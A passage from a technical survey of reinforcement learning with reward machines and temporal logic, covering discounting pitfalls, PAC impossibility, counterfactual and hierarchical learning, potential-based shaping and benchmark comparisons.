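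*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) uses another automaton, the *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton*. It has an initial part and an accepting part, and jumps from the first to the second take no time. In the product, these jumps become extra actions. In this example, the agent jumps when it is ready to commit to staying in the safe area, and if it leaves afterwards, the automaton enters a state from which it can never accept. For formulas with no "until" inside an "always", the automaton's size is only exponential in the length of the formula, but for other LTL formulas it is nearly as large as a Rabin automaton.

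### Why discounted rewards can favour the wrong policy

The agent still needs rewards, but rewarding it at accepting states and discounting as usual can change which policy is best. Alur, Bansal and colleagues prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that this problem arises even for "eventually reach the goal".

Suppose a robot with coffee can cross a wet floor, which gets it to the office at once half the time and otherwise disables it. It can also wait for a lift, which takes it to the office with probability 0.01 on each step. Waiting succeeds with probability 1. But if success earns 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the value $v$ of waiting satisfies

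$$v = 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.9\,v, \qquad \text{so} \quad v = \frac{0.01}{0.109} = 0.09.$$

Crossing the floor is worth 0.5, so the agent takes the risk. With $\gamma = 0.999$, waiting is worth 0.91, so the agent makes the safer choice and waits. With a slower lift, arriving with probability 0.00001 per step, waiting is worth only 0.01, so the agent again crosses the floor.

The designer could pick a discount factor to suit the lift, but she usually doesn't know the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues show that in some environments, no discounted reward machine works for every set of probabilities, whatever its rewards. Methods for full LTL have the same weakness. Several are correct if a setting such as the discount factor is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the unknown probabilities. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes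 them as replacing the LTL goal with a proxy that matches it only in a limit they can't reach.

In the coffee task, too, a discounted reward of 1 for delivery favors delivering soon, whereas the formula alone only requires delivering at some point. The best policies for these two goals match in the corridor, where moves always succeed, but they can differ in a building with wet floors, where moves can fail.

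### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

Alur and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm, whether or not it uses rewards, can give the standard *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee for safety tasks, such as "never break the vase". Under this guarantee, the user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $p$, and with probability at least $1 - p$ the algorithm outputs a policy more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum at most $N$ times. The number $N$ may depend on $\varepsilon$, $p$, the length of the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee do exist for discounted rewards.

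The proof uses two environments that are almost impossible to tell apart. A robot in room A can stay or move to room B, from which it can't return.

- **World 1:** Room A is perfectly safe. In room B, the robot breaks the vase with a tiny probability $\delta$ on each step.
- **World 2:** Room B is perfectly safe, and room A carries the risk.

In world 1, the robot has to stay in room A forever, because it will eventually break the vase if it leaves. A policy that succeeds there with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ must therefore stay forever with at least that probability. In world 2, staying forever is certain to break the vase, so the same policy succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, no policy is near-optimal in both worlds.

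The guarantee has to hold for every accident probability $\delta$, however small, but no fixed number of steps can rule out a tiny risk, as in the safe-area example behind geometric LTL. If $\delta = 10^{-7}$ per step, a million steps pass without an accident about 90% of the time, and the data then look the same as if accidents were impossible.

To complete the proof, suppose a PAC algorithm exists, with $p = 0.1$ and some number $N$. Choose $\delta$ small enough that the probability of an accident during its first $2N + 1$ policies is at most 0.1. Then in each world, with probability at least 0.8, no accident occurs and at most $N$ of these policies are bad. Every accident-free run is at least as likely in a third world where both rooms are perfectly safe. So in that world, with probability at least 0.8, at most $N$ of the policies are bad for world 1, and the same holds for world 2. But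 each of the $2N + 1$ policies is bad for at least one of the two worlds, so these events can't both happen in the same run, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. This is a contradiction, so no PAC algorithm exists.

With small changes, the proof also works for reaching a goal. At about the same time, Yang, Littman and Carbin identified exactly which LTL formulas have a PAC algorithm. As Alur and colleagues report, these are the *finitary* formulas, for which some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the trace satisfies them. "At the office in two steps" is finitary, but the coffee formula isn't, because an agent that has gone a thousand steps without coffee may still succeed. The coffee formula's machine is tiny, but no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal probability of eventual delivery in every environment after a fixed number of samples.

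### Ways around the result

**Discounting** makes the distant future matter less. Suppose the robot receives $1 - \gamma$ for each step on which the vase is intact, with $\gamma = 0.99$, so that its return is 1 if the vase never breaks. For $\delta = 10^{-7}$, choosing the wrong room lowers its expected return by only about 0.00001. Either room is then good enough, and the robot doesn't need to know which world it is in. At one step per second, however, a robot in the wrong room breaks the vase after about 116 days on average. Geometric LTL, whose operators expire, makes a similar trade-off.

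**A time limit** makes any task finitary. "Don't break the vase in the next 1,000 steps" therefore has a PAC algorithm. However, the agent may have to track the remaining time, which can make the product 1,000 times larger. Writing a task in LTLf does not by itself make it finitary, because a finite trace can still be arbitrarily long. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that LTLf tasks are problems of reaching a goal.

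**Known bounds on the probabilities** rule out risks that are too small to detect. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.01, a thousand steps in a risky room would pass without an accident only about 4 times in 100,000. A robot that knows which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities, also knows which room carries the risk. This information is rarely available for a physical robot, but a designer who programmed the random events in a simulator can look it up.

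**Learning in the limit** requires only that the policies eventually approach the optimum, with no fixed number of samples. Alur and colleagues left open whether this is possible for LTL. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proved that it is, by translating the task into a reward machine and maximizing the average reward per step over an infinite run.

Its main example, "visit the petrol station exactly once", shows why the machine is necessary. If rewards depend only on the latest step, a car that visits once and then drives around forever has the same long-run average reward as one that never visits. A machine that tracks whether the car has visited never, once or more than once can give a reward of 1 per step only in the "once" state. The learning method solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors approaching 1.

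Palasamudram and colleagues instead guess the missing bound. In stage $k$, their algorithm assumes that no possible transition has a probability below $1/2^k$, and it lowers its tolerance and failure probability at the same rate. The guess is eventually low enough, and with probability 1, the algorithm outputs only optimal policies after some finite stage. This convergence doesn't contradict the impossibility result because the algorithm can't detect when it has reached that stage.

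Both methods are hard to scale. The first has no implementation, and the second stores an estimate for every combination of state, action and next state. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) presents an algorithm that stores only one value per state and action. For a product with 10,000 states and 4 actions, that is 40,000 values instead of up to 400 million. The algorithm is Q-learning without a discount factor, with values fixed at 1 for the goal and 0 for failure. On standard benchmarks, it found the optimal policy with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method.

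Their proof requires that the agent can't postpone the end of the episode forever. The corridor violates this condition, because the agent can walk back and forth between cells 2 and 3. The standard remedy is to merge every group of states in which the agent can stay indefinitely. In the corridor's product, this merges all the cells without coffee into one state and those with coffee into another, leaving the two working states of the reward machine. To merge states, the learner has to know which moves are possible. The merged problem also has no discounting, so it no longer favours short routes.

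## Training the agent with the reward machine

A reward machine speeds up learning only if the learning algorithm uses it. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a baseline that uses only the machine's current state and three methods that also use its rules: counterfactual experiences, hierarchical learning and automated reward shaping.

The examples use the five-cell corridor, whose reward machine is in $u_0$ until the agent has coffee and in $u_1$ afterwards. They set $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and table entries start at 0 unless stated otherwise.

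### Q-learning on the product MDP

The baseline is ordinary Q-learning with the machine state added to the table. Suppose action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the machine moves from $u$ to $u'$, and the agent receives reward $r$. The algorithm then updates one entry:

$$q(s,u,a) \leftarrow q(s,u,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u',a') - q(s,u,a)\,\right]$$

In the corridor, this takes 16 entries instead of ten, two for each of the eight pairs the agent can be in before it finishes. The usual convergence guarantee applies, and a designer can replace Q-learning with any other reinforcement learning algorithm.

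The baseline treats the machine state as part of the agent's situation and never looks up the machine's rules. An agent moving at random therefore still takes 34 steps on average to reach its first reward. Even if it then took the best route every time, the entry for its first move would stay at 0 until the sixth delivery.

### Learning from steps at other stages

When the agent enters the office without coffee, the program running the machine can work out that the same step would have paid 1 with coffee. *Counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM) makes this calculation after every step, for every machine state $\bar u$ in which the task is still under way. The learner receives the whole set of records:

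$$\bigl\{\langle s, \bar u, a, \bar r, s', \bar u'\rangle : \bar u \in U\bigr\}, \qquad \bar u' = \delta_u(\bar u, L(s,a,s')), \quad \bar r = \delta_r(\bar u)(s,a,s').$$

One of these records is the real experience and the rest are counterfactual. The learner applies the baseline's update to every record, which takes two extra lines of code in tabular Q-learning.

For the step from cell 3 into the office without coffee, the two records are:

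- **Real:** in cell 3 with the machine in $u_0$, moving right earns 0 and leaves the machine in $u_0$. The entry stays at 0.
- **Counterfactual:** in cell 3 with the machine in $u_1$, moving right earns 1 and completes the task. The entry rises from 0 to 0.5.

The learner thus gets its first useful reward when the agent first enters the office, with or without coffee. A random walker starting in cell 2 needs 14 steps on average to get there, the same as for the coffee machine, which is equally far away. It needs 34 steps on average to earn the first real reward.

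In the 10-step episode where the agent visits the office empty-handed, goes back for coffee and then delivers it, the baseline changes only the entry for "right in cell 3 with coffee", which rises to 0.5. With CRM, that entry rises to 0.75, and "right in cell 2 with coffee" reaches 0.225. Without CRM, the agent would have needed two deliveries to learn these values.

The transfer also works in the other direction. If an agent that already has coffee moves from cell 1 back into cell 0, the step updates the entry for first fetching coffee. Some of the records are useless because they describe situations that can't happen, such as being in cell 0 without coffee. They take computing time but do no harm.

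CRM requires an *off-policy* learner, one that can learn from steps its current policy would not have taken. Q-learning qualifies because its target uses the best next action in the table, whatever the agent does next.

### Why counterfactual records are valid evidence

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning with CRM converges to an optimal policy in the limit, under the usual conditions for Q-learning. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning requires the next state in each record to come from the correct transition probabilities. CRM's records meet this condition because

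$$p(\langle s', \bar u' \rangle \mid \langle s, \bar u \rangle, a) = p(s' \mid s, a).$$

The machine state does not affect how the environment draws $s'$, and a fixed rule determines the next machine state. A step from cell 3 to cell 4 is therefore equally good evidence about both stages of the task. CRM reuses the observed movement and recalculates only the reward and the next machine state.

The argument fails if the stage of the task changes what actions do. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) study a simulated treatment in which a patient's symptoms worsen with probability 0.75 per step. Once the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order, the symptoms improve with probability 0.75 instead. A step taken before this switch is misleading evidence about what happens after it, so they let each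 step update only the automaton states that share its transition probabilities. The corridor example would need the same restriction if the robot slipped more often with a full cup than with empty hands.

CRM also helps little when no stage gives useful practice for another. Toro Icarte and colleagues built such a task for a simulated running robot, which has to pass five markers along a line and gets a large reward only at the fifth. The robot can't reach the last marker without passing the others, so no earlier step would have earned the large reward at any stage. In the corridor, by contrast, the agent can easily wander into the office too early.

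### One table, several tables or a neural network

CRM is a simpler version of *Q-learning for reward machines* (QRM), which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. QRM keeps a separate function $q_u$ for each machine state and updates all of them after every step:

$$q_u(s,a) \leftarrow q_u(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,\delta_r(u)(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} q_{u'}(s',a') - q_u(s,a)\,\right], \qquad u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')).$$

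With tables, QRM is the same as CRM, because splitting one large table by machine state gives the same entries and updates. QRM can also use steps taken in one task to learn others. In an office with three tasks, whose machines have 13 states in total, an agent on patrol that happens to pass the office also improves its estimates for delivering coffee and mail.

The two methods differ when neural networks replace the tables. QRM trains one network per machine state, whereas CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. In a game with moving balls, CRM needed a larger network to match QRM, with three layers of 1,024 units rather than the six layers of 64 in each of QRM's networks. CRM is much easier to program because the designer only has to add the extra records to the *replay buffer*, the store of past steps from which the network learns. Neither method is guaranteed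 to converge with neural networks.

Other methods build on the same buffer. Olivieri and colleagues first copy each attempt once for every state of the automaton, then apply hindsight relabelling to the copies, which treats a place the agent reached as if it had been the goal. An automaton with $|Q|$ states yields $2|Q|$ artificial records this way. *About Time* (2025) extends counterfactual records to reward machines with clocks by calculating the reward a step would have given at another clock reading or after a different delay. In a taxi task with time constraints, this raised returns and shortened episodes.

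### Learning one option per edge

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines* (HRM) divides the task into options, one for each pair of machine states with a transition between them, including transitions from a state to itself. The option for moving from $u$ to $u_t$ can start whenever the machine is in $u$, and it stops as soon as the machine leaves $u$. A high-level policy chooses which option to run next.

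The coffee task with a breakable vase has six such options. A designer can drop the two that only wait and the two that break the vase, which leaves "get coffee" and "go to the office". If the agent has to bring both coffee and mail, in either order, the machine has five options that make progress. The high-level policy can then learn to collect the closer item first.

Each option has its own reward:

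- the machine's usual reward, on every step
- a bonus $r^+$ if the machine moves to the option's target state
- an adjustment $r^-$, usually a penalty, if it moves to some other state.

Toro Icarte and colleagues used $r^+ = 1$ and $r^- = 0$ in their grid experiments. HRM uses counterfactual records to update all options after every step. In the corridor, entering cell 0 therefore rewards the "get coffee" option and entering cell 4 rewards the "go to the office" option, whichever option the agent is following. A random walker starting in cell 2 takes 4 steps on average to reach one end or the other, compared with 14 to reach CRM's first useful reward.

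The high-level policy learns faster too, because it treats a whole option as a single decision. If an option takes $k$ steps from $s$ to $s'$ and earns a discounted reward of $R_k$, the target for choosing it is

$$R_k + \gamma^k \max_{u'_t} q(s', u', u'_t).$$

On the best route, a delivery takes two decisions. The value of the first decision changes on the second delivery, not the sixth.

### Why the options are short-sighted

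Learning this quickly can keep the agent from finding the best policy. In the earlier example with a second coffee machine in cell 5, just beyond the office, the option "get coffee" ends with a bonus of 1 at either machine. From cell 2, the agent reaches the left machine on the second step, where the bonus is worth $0.9$, and the right machine on the third, where it is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The agent therefore learns to go left under this option.

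CRM assigns the two machines different values because its target includes the rest of the task. Entering cell 0 is worth $0.9 \times 0.729 = 0.656$, since the office is still four steps away. Entering cell 5 is worth $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, since the office is only one step away. CRM therefore learns the shorter overall route, which goes past the office to cell 5, even though cell 5 takes one step longer to reach than cell 0.

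The high-level policy can't correct the option, because there is only one option for getting coffee and that option's policy decides which coffee machine to visit. A designer could define a separate event and reward machine state for each coffee machine, so that the high-level policy learns to choose between them, but she would have to know beforehand that the difference matters.

The same problem appeared when a simulated robot had to run back and forth between two points. Its options rewarded it for reaching the next point as soon as possible, so it arrived at full speed and overshot before it could turn. With CRM the robot learned to brake before the turn.

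HRM works best when finishing each part quickly is also good for the whole task, as in the run past five markers. The agent gets a bonus at each marker, so it can start learning before it reaches the last one.

### Extra rewards for progress

A designer can also add rewards to the ones the machine already pays. This is risky if the agent can collect them without finishing the task. Suppose the agent gets an extra 0.2 for every step to the left until it has coffee. The direct route is then worth $0.2 + 0.18 + 0.59 = 0.97$. Walking back and forth between cells 2 and 1 forever is worth

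$$0.2 + 0.9^2 \times 0.2 + 0.9^4 \times 0.2 + \dots = \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.81} = 1.05,$$

so the best policy is never to fetch the coffee. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a real case. Two researchers training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle rewarded it for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It rode in circles around the starting point.

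Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids such loops. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

An agent that gains by moving to a state with a higher potential has to pay the gain back when it returns. This is *potential-based shaping*, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever numbers the designer chooses. To see why, take the equation that defines the optimal values,

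$$q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q^*(s',a')\,\right],$$

and subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides. Adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right gives

$$q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\bigl(q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\bigr)\right].$$

This is the same equation for the shaped reward, and its solution is $q^* - \Phi$. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action doesn't change. No other form of shaping guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment and the reward. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training.

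### Computing the potentials from the machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials automatically by treating the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can choose the next event. The value of a machine state is then

$$v(u) = \max_{\sigma}\bigl[\,\delta_r(u,\sigma) + \gamma\, v(\delta_u(u,\sigma))\,\bigr],$$

where $\sigma$ is a set of events and terminal states have value 0. *Value iteration* starts with every value at 0 and applies this formula until nothing changes. For the coffee task, $v(u_1) = 1$ because the event "office" earns 1 immediately, and $v(u_0) = 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ because coffee has to come first.

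The potential is the negative of this value, so $\Phi(u_0) = -0.9$ and $\Phi(u_1) = -1$. The table shows the shaping rewards for this potential and for the opposite sign, $\Phi = +v$, in the corridor with a vase in cell 5.

| Step | Task reward | Shaping with $-v$ | Shaping with $+v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in $u_0$ | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Get coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase before coffee | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
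| Stay in $u_1$ | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Deliver the coffee | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Break the vase after coffee | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With the negative sign, the agent gets 0.9 or 1 for breaking the vase. This looks like an invitation to break it, but the shaping rewards over a whole episode of $N$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(u_{t+1}) - \Phi(u_t)\bigr) = \gamma^N \Phi(u_N) - \Phi(u_0) = 0 + 0.9.$$

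Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends remain. Two episodes confirm the sum:

- **Best route:** $0.09 + 0 + 0.081 + 0.0729 + 0.0656 + 0.5905 = 0.9$
- **Straight to the vase:** $0.09 + 0.081 + 0.729 = 0.9$

An agent that walks around forever without coffee also collects $0.09/(1-0.9) = 0.9$. Delivering coffee by the best route is now worth $0.9 + 0.59 = 1.49$ and breaking the vase is worth 0.9, so the gap is still 0.59. With the positive sign, every episode loses 0.9 and the ranking is again unchanged.

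### Where the guarantee depends on the ending

The sum comes to 0.9 only if the potential is zero when the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, the agent prefers the exit with a reward of 0 whenever the discount factor is above about 0.1. For the same reason, a designer can't give the broken vase a lower potential than a successful delivery, because that would add a real penalty to the task.

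Time limits cause the same problem. Suppose each episode stops after 10 steps, and the potentials are those computed with the negative sign. An agent that still has no coffee gains $0.9 - 0.9^{10} \times 0.9 = 0.586$ from shaping, while an agent that has fetched coffee but not delivered it gains only $0.9 - 0.9^{10} = 0.551$. The time limit therefore creates a small reward for not fetching coffee. Grześ recommends setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops, which restores the total from shaping to 0.9 in both cases.

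### Does the shaping encourage progress?

Toro Icarte and colleagues say that the negative sign encourages the agent to make progress, since waiting earns 0.1 per step with coffee and only 0.09 without. But the step that fetches the coffee earns 0. An agent that fetches coffee and then waits forever collects $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ from shaping, the same as one that never fetches it. The higher rewards after coffee only make up for the 0.09 the agent missed on the fetching step.

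Any encouragement must therefore come early in learning, before the estimates are accurate, and its effect depends on their initial values. The next table shows an estimate after its first update, for initial values of 0 and 2. Toro Icarte and colleagues used 2 in their grid experiments.

| Step | Start 0, $-v$ | Start 0, $+v$ | Start 2, $-v$ | Start 2, $+v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in $u_0$ | 0.045 | −0.045 | 1.945 | 1.855 |
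| Get coffee | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Break the vase before coffee | 0.45 | −0.45 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| Stay in $u_1$ | 0.05 | −0.05 | 1.95 | 1.85 |
| Deliver the coffee | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The negative sign makes getting coffee look worse than waiting, whichever starting value the table uses. If the table starts at 0, an agent in cell 1 that has tried both directions prefers to walk away from the coffee machine, and an agent next to the vase prefers to break it. The claim does hold for the last step, since delivering the coffee looks better than waiting.

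At both starting values, the positive sign makes getting coffee look better than waiting and makes breaking the vase look worst. This agrees with Klassen's account of the 1999 paper, which suggests choosing a potential close to the true optimal value. In one of that paper's experiments, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. But when the table starts at 2, the positive sign wrongly makes delivering the coffee look much worse than waiting.

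Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains these patterns. Given the same experiences, Q-learning with shaping that starts from $q_0(s,a)$ makes the same updates as Q-learning without shaping that starts from $q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. Under the usual exploration rules, including ε-greedy, both also choose actions with the same probabilities. So shaping with the negative sign and initial values of 0 is equivalent to learning without shaping from initial values of −0.9 without coffee and −1 with it. These values are too low, so any familiar action soon looks better than an untried one. Wiewiora warns that with such low values, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the initial values are too high, it grows only polynomially in deterministic environments.

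When the value estimates start at 2, shaping with the negative sign is equivalent to starting them at 1.1 and 1. These values are still high enough to make the agent explore, but much closer to the true values, which are at most 1. That probably explains why shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the grid experiments, even though it makes fetching coffee look unattractive. It may also partly explain why shaping didn't help with neural networks, whose first estimates are usually near 0.

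A designer can keep the order of potentials that the positive sign gives and still correct for the starting value. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. If the task gives a reward of 0 on ordinary steps, the constant is minus the starting value. With a starting value of 2, the potentials become $0.9 - 2 = -1.1$ and $1 - 2 = -1$. After one update, the estimates for getting coffee and delivering it both stay at 2, while those for waiting fall to 1.955 without coffee and 1.95 with it, and the estimate for breaking the vase falls to at most 1.55. Each step that makes progress therefore has a higher estimate than waiting from the first time the agent tries it.

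The starting value matters even with a perfect potential. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose tables started at 0 learned quickly, but those whose tables started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

Potentials computed from a machine are also much less informative than the true values. They depend only on the machine state, so in cell 2 the agent gets the same shaping reward for going left or right. It still has to find the coffee machine by exploring. The designer would need a potential based on distance, which requires a map, to reward each step towards the coffee machine.

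### Computing cost and choice of method

The methods differ in how much computation they need for each step in the environment.

| Method | Updates per step | In the coffee task | Optimal in the limit, with tables? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product MDP | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| CRM or QRM | One per non-terminal machine state | 2 | Yes |
| HRM | One per option, plus one when an option ends | 6, or 2 without the useless options | Not always |
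| Shaping | 1, plus looking up two potentials | 1 | Yes, if terminal potentials are zero |

In the hardest office task, training took 2.5 seconds with the baseline, 3.3 with shaping, 11.9 with CRM and 16.1 with HRM. The relative gap was much smaller for a single task with neural networks on a graphics processor, at 3.1 hours for the baseline, 3.4 for CRM and 3.8 for HRM, because the processor computes many updates in parallel. The gap grew again when one agent learned ten tasks at once, with CRM taking 23.4 hours and HRM 37.1, because both generate records for every machine state of every task. When there are too many machine states, QRM can update a random subset of them after each step.

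CRM is a good default when the agent can take only a limited number of steps in the environment and the stages of the task share the same dynamics. It finds the best policy in the limit and needs no bonuses or potentials. HRM is a better choice if the agent would otherwise almost never see a reward, or if getting a decent policy soon matters more than getting the best one later. The baseline suits on-policy learners and tasks whose stages change what actions do. Shaping adds almost no computation and can be combined with CRM, but the designer should first calculate a few updates by hand to check that they give the desired steps higher values than waiting.

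## How much faster agents learn

In most published tests, an agent that uses the reward machine's rules needs several times fewer steps to learn a task than an agent that sees only the machine state. The gain varies widely. On one task, the agent without the rules never learned, and on another task, one method that used the rules barely helped.

### Grids, bouncing balls and a running robot

In four simulated environments, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM, HRM and reward shaping with a baseline of ordinary learning on the product MDP. Later papers build on one of these environments, the office grid.

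| Environment and task | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Office grid, four delivery and patrol tasks | 60 | CRM soon solved all four optimally; HRM started faster but settled on worse routes |
| Crafting grid, ten tasks such as making a bridge | 60 | Same order, with the baseline much further behind |
| Water world, touching coloured balls in a given order as they bounce around a box | 20 | CRM found the best policies; HRM again started faster |
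| Running robot, laps between two points | 20 | About 9 laps per episode with CRM and 6 with HRM |
| Running robot, a chain of five markers | 20 | HRM reached the last marker in under 90 steps; CRM took 120 in some runs and was unreliable |

The effect is largest on the lap task, in which the agent controls a cheetah-like robot by choosing how much force to apply to each of its six joints. The agent receives a reward of 1,000 for each lap and a small penalty for using force. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained the baseline for 30 million steps, which took over three days. Its policy was still no better than random movement, so no speed-up factor can be calculated for this task.

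HRM ended ahead of CRM only on the chain of markers, where practice at one stage is of little use at another.

CRM still outperformed the baseline when the agent had to learn only the hardest office task, but by a smaller margin than with several tasks, because CRM could no longer use steps from one task to learn the others. The first experiments with reward machines, in 2018, covered only the case of several tasks, which had led some readers to conclude wrongly that the method worked only there.

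Shaping helped the baseline and CRM on the grids but made HRM worse there. In water world with ten tasks, it made every method worse. Toro Icarte and colleagues were not sure why shaping hurt HRM, but found that it could help slightly with other bonuses and initial values.

How close HRM's final policies come to optimal depends on the measure. Suppose the best policy finishes a task in 100 steps and HRM's policy needs 104. HRM's policy then gets $100/104 = 0.96$ of the optimal average reward per step, the measure used in the experiments. Its discounted return is only $0.9^4 = 0.66$ of the optimum with $\gamma = 0.9$, and 0.41 with $\gamma = 0.8$.

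### Fewer steps, more computation

CRM and HRM save steps in the environment but do more work after each one. The table gives average running times.

| Environment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Crafting, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Crafting, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
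| Running robot, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Running robot, chain | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

With ten crafting tasks, CRM took 38 times as long as the baseline. Steps in a simulated grid take almost no time, so the baseline could take many more of them in the same period. More steps would not be enough on every task, as the 30 million steps of the running robot show. With neural networks on a graphics processor, the extra updates added little time as long as the agent learned a single task, and in the lap task both CRM and HRM finished sooner than the baseline. CRM's extra updates are also easy to justify on a physical robot, where a step may take longer than all the computation that follows it.

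### Learning the environment once

The methods described so far are *model-free*, meaning they learn the values of actions without estimating the transition probabilities. A *model-based* agent estimates these probabilities and plans with them. R-MAX, the algorithm Toro Icarte and colleagues used in their work on advice, is model-based. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state and treats an action as known in that state after $m$ tries. Until then, it assigns the action the highest possible return, so the agent seeks out actions it hasn't tried enough. R-MAX plans again each time an action becomes known.

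On the product MDP, R-MAX has to repeat this work for every machine state. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, remove the repetition with an algorithm called QR-Max. It relies on the fact that the transition probabilities of the product split into two factors:

$$P(s', u' \mid s, u, a) = p(s' \mid s, a)\; P(u' \mid u, s').$$

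The first factor describes where the action leads, which doesn't depend on the machine state. The second describes how the machine responds when the agent enters $s'$, which doesn't depend on how the agent got there. QR-Max keeps separate counts for the two factors, with a threshold of $m_E$ tries for the environment and $m_U$ for the machine. The number of visits it may need before everything is known is

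$$|S||A|\,m_E + |S||U|\,m_U, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad |S||U||A|\,m$$

for R-MAX on the product.

Take a grid of 225 cells with 4 actions and a machine with 8 states. Trapasso and colleagues used a threshold of 39 tries for the environment. One observation is enough for the machine, because its response to an event is always the same. QR-Max then needs up to

$$225 \times 4 \times 39 + 225 \times 8 \times 1 = 35{,}100 + 1{,}800 = 36{,}900$$

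visits, while R-MAX needs up to $225 \times 8 \times 4 \times 39 = 280{,}800$. The ratio is 7.6, and it rises with the number of machine states, because extra machine states add only to the small second term.

QR-Max always observes the current machine state but has to learn the machine's rules from how that state changes. A variant, QR-MaxRM, observes the state too but has the rules from the start, so it can add counterfactual records as CRM does. Trapasso and colleagues tested both on grids where the agent's moves go wrong 20% of the time. The table shows the average number of steps, over ten runs, before the agent's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of an optimal policy.

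| Task | R-MAX | QRM | QR-Max (rules unknown) | QR-MaxRM (rules known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a letter, then coffee, then go to the office (10 by 10, no walls) | 49,759 | 162,040 | 14,483 | 4,150 |
| Patrol four points, fetch coffee and mail, go to the office (12 by 9) | 272,080 | 225,140 | 24,222 | 3,125 |
| Deliver coffee from one of two machines (15 by 15 maze) | 82,000 | 9,910,340 | 20,150 | 5,630 |

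The maze has an ordinary coffee machine nearby that gives a reward of 1 and a better one further away that gives 1,000. QRM needed almost ten million steps because it kept returning to the nearby machine and rarely went far enough to find the other. It explores by acting at random 10% of the time, whereas R-MAX and QR-Max head for whatever they haven't tried. R-MAX was 120 times faster than QRM even though QRM had the reward machine's rules and R-MAX didn't, so on this task the way an agent explored mattered far more than whether it knew those rules.

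Trapasso and colleagues note that settings such as the learning rate strongly affect model-free methods like QRM. They ran QRM with a learning rate of 0.1, while Toro Icarte and colleagues had used 0.5 on their grids. A better-tuned QRM might have narrowed the gap.

### What the rules themselves are worth

Trapasso and colleagues ran a larger comparison that separates how much the rules help from how much a better learning algorithm helps. They tested six algorithms on five office tasks and three maps, with 30 runs for each combination. These are the average numbers of training steps on the largest map.

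| Learning method | Rules unknown | Rules known | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free (Q-learning, QRM) | 1,819,687 | 479,702 | 3.8 |
| R-MAX on the product | 567,680 | 97,639 | 5.8 |
| QR-Max | 116,237 | 25,222 | 4.6 |

All six algorithms receive the machine state as input, so each ratio measures only the benefit of the rules. The paper's text gives this benefit as 10 to 50 times for the model-based methods, but its averages on all three maps show 4 to 6 times.

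The ratio for QR-Max is probably still too high. The results on the smallest map contain an odd pattern.

| Task | Machine states before the end | R-MAX with rules | QR-MaxRM |
|---|---|---|---|
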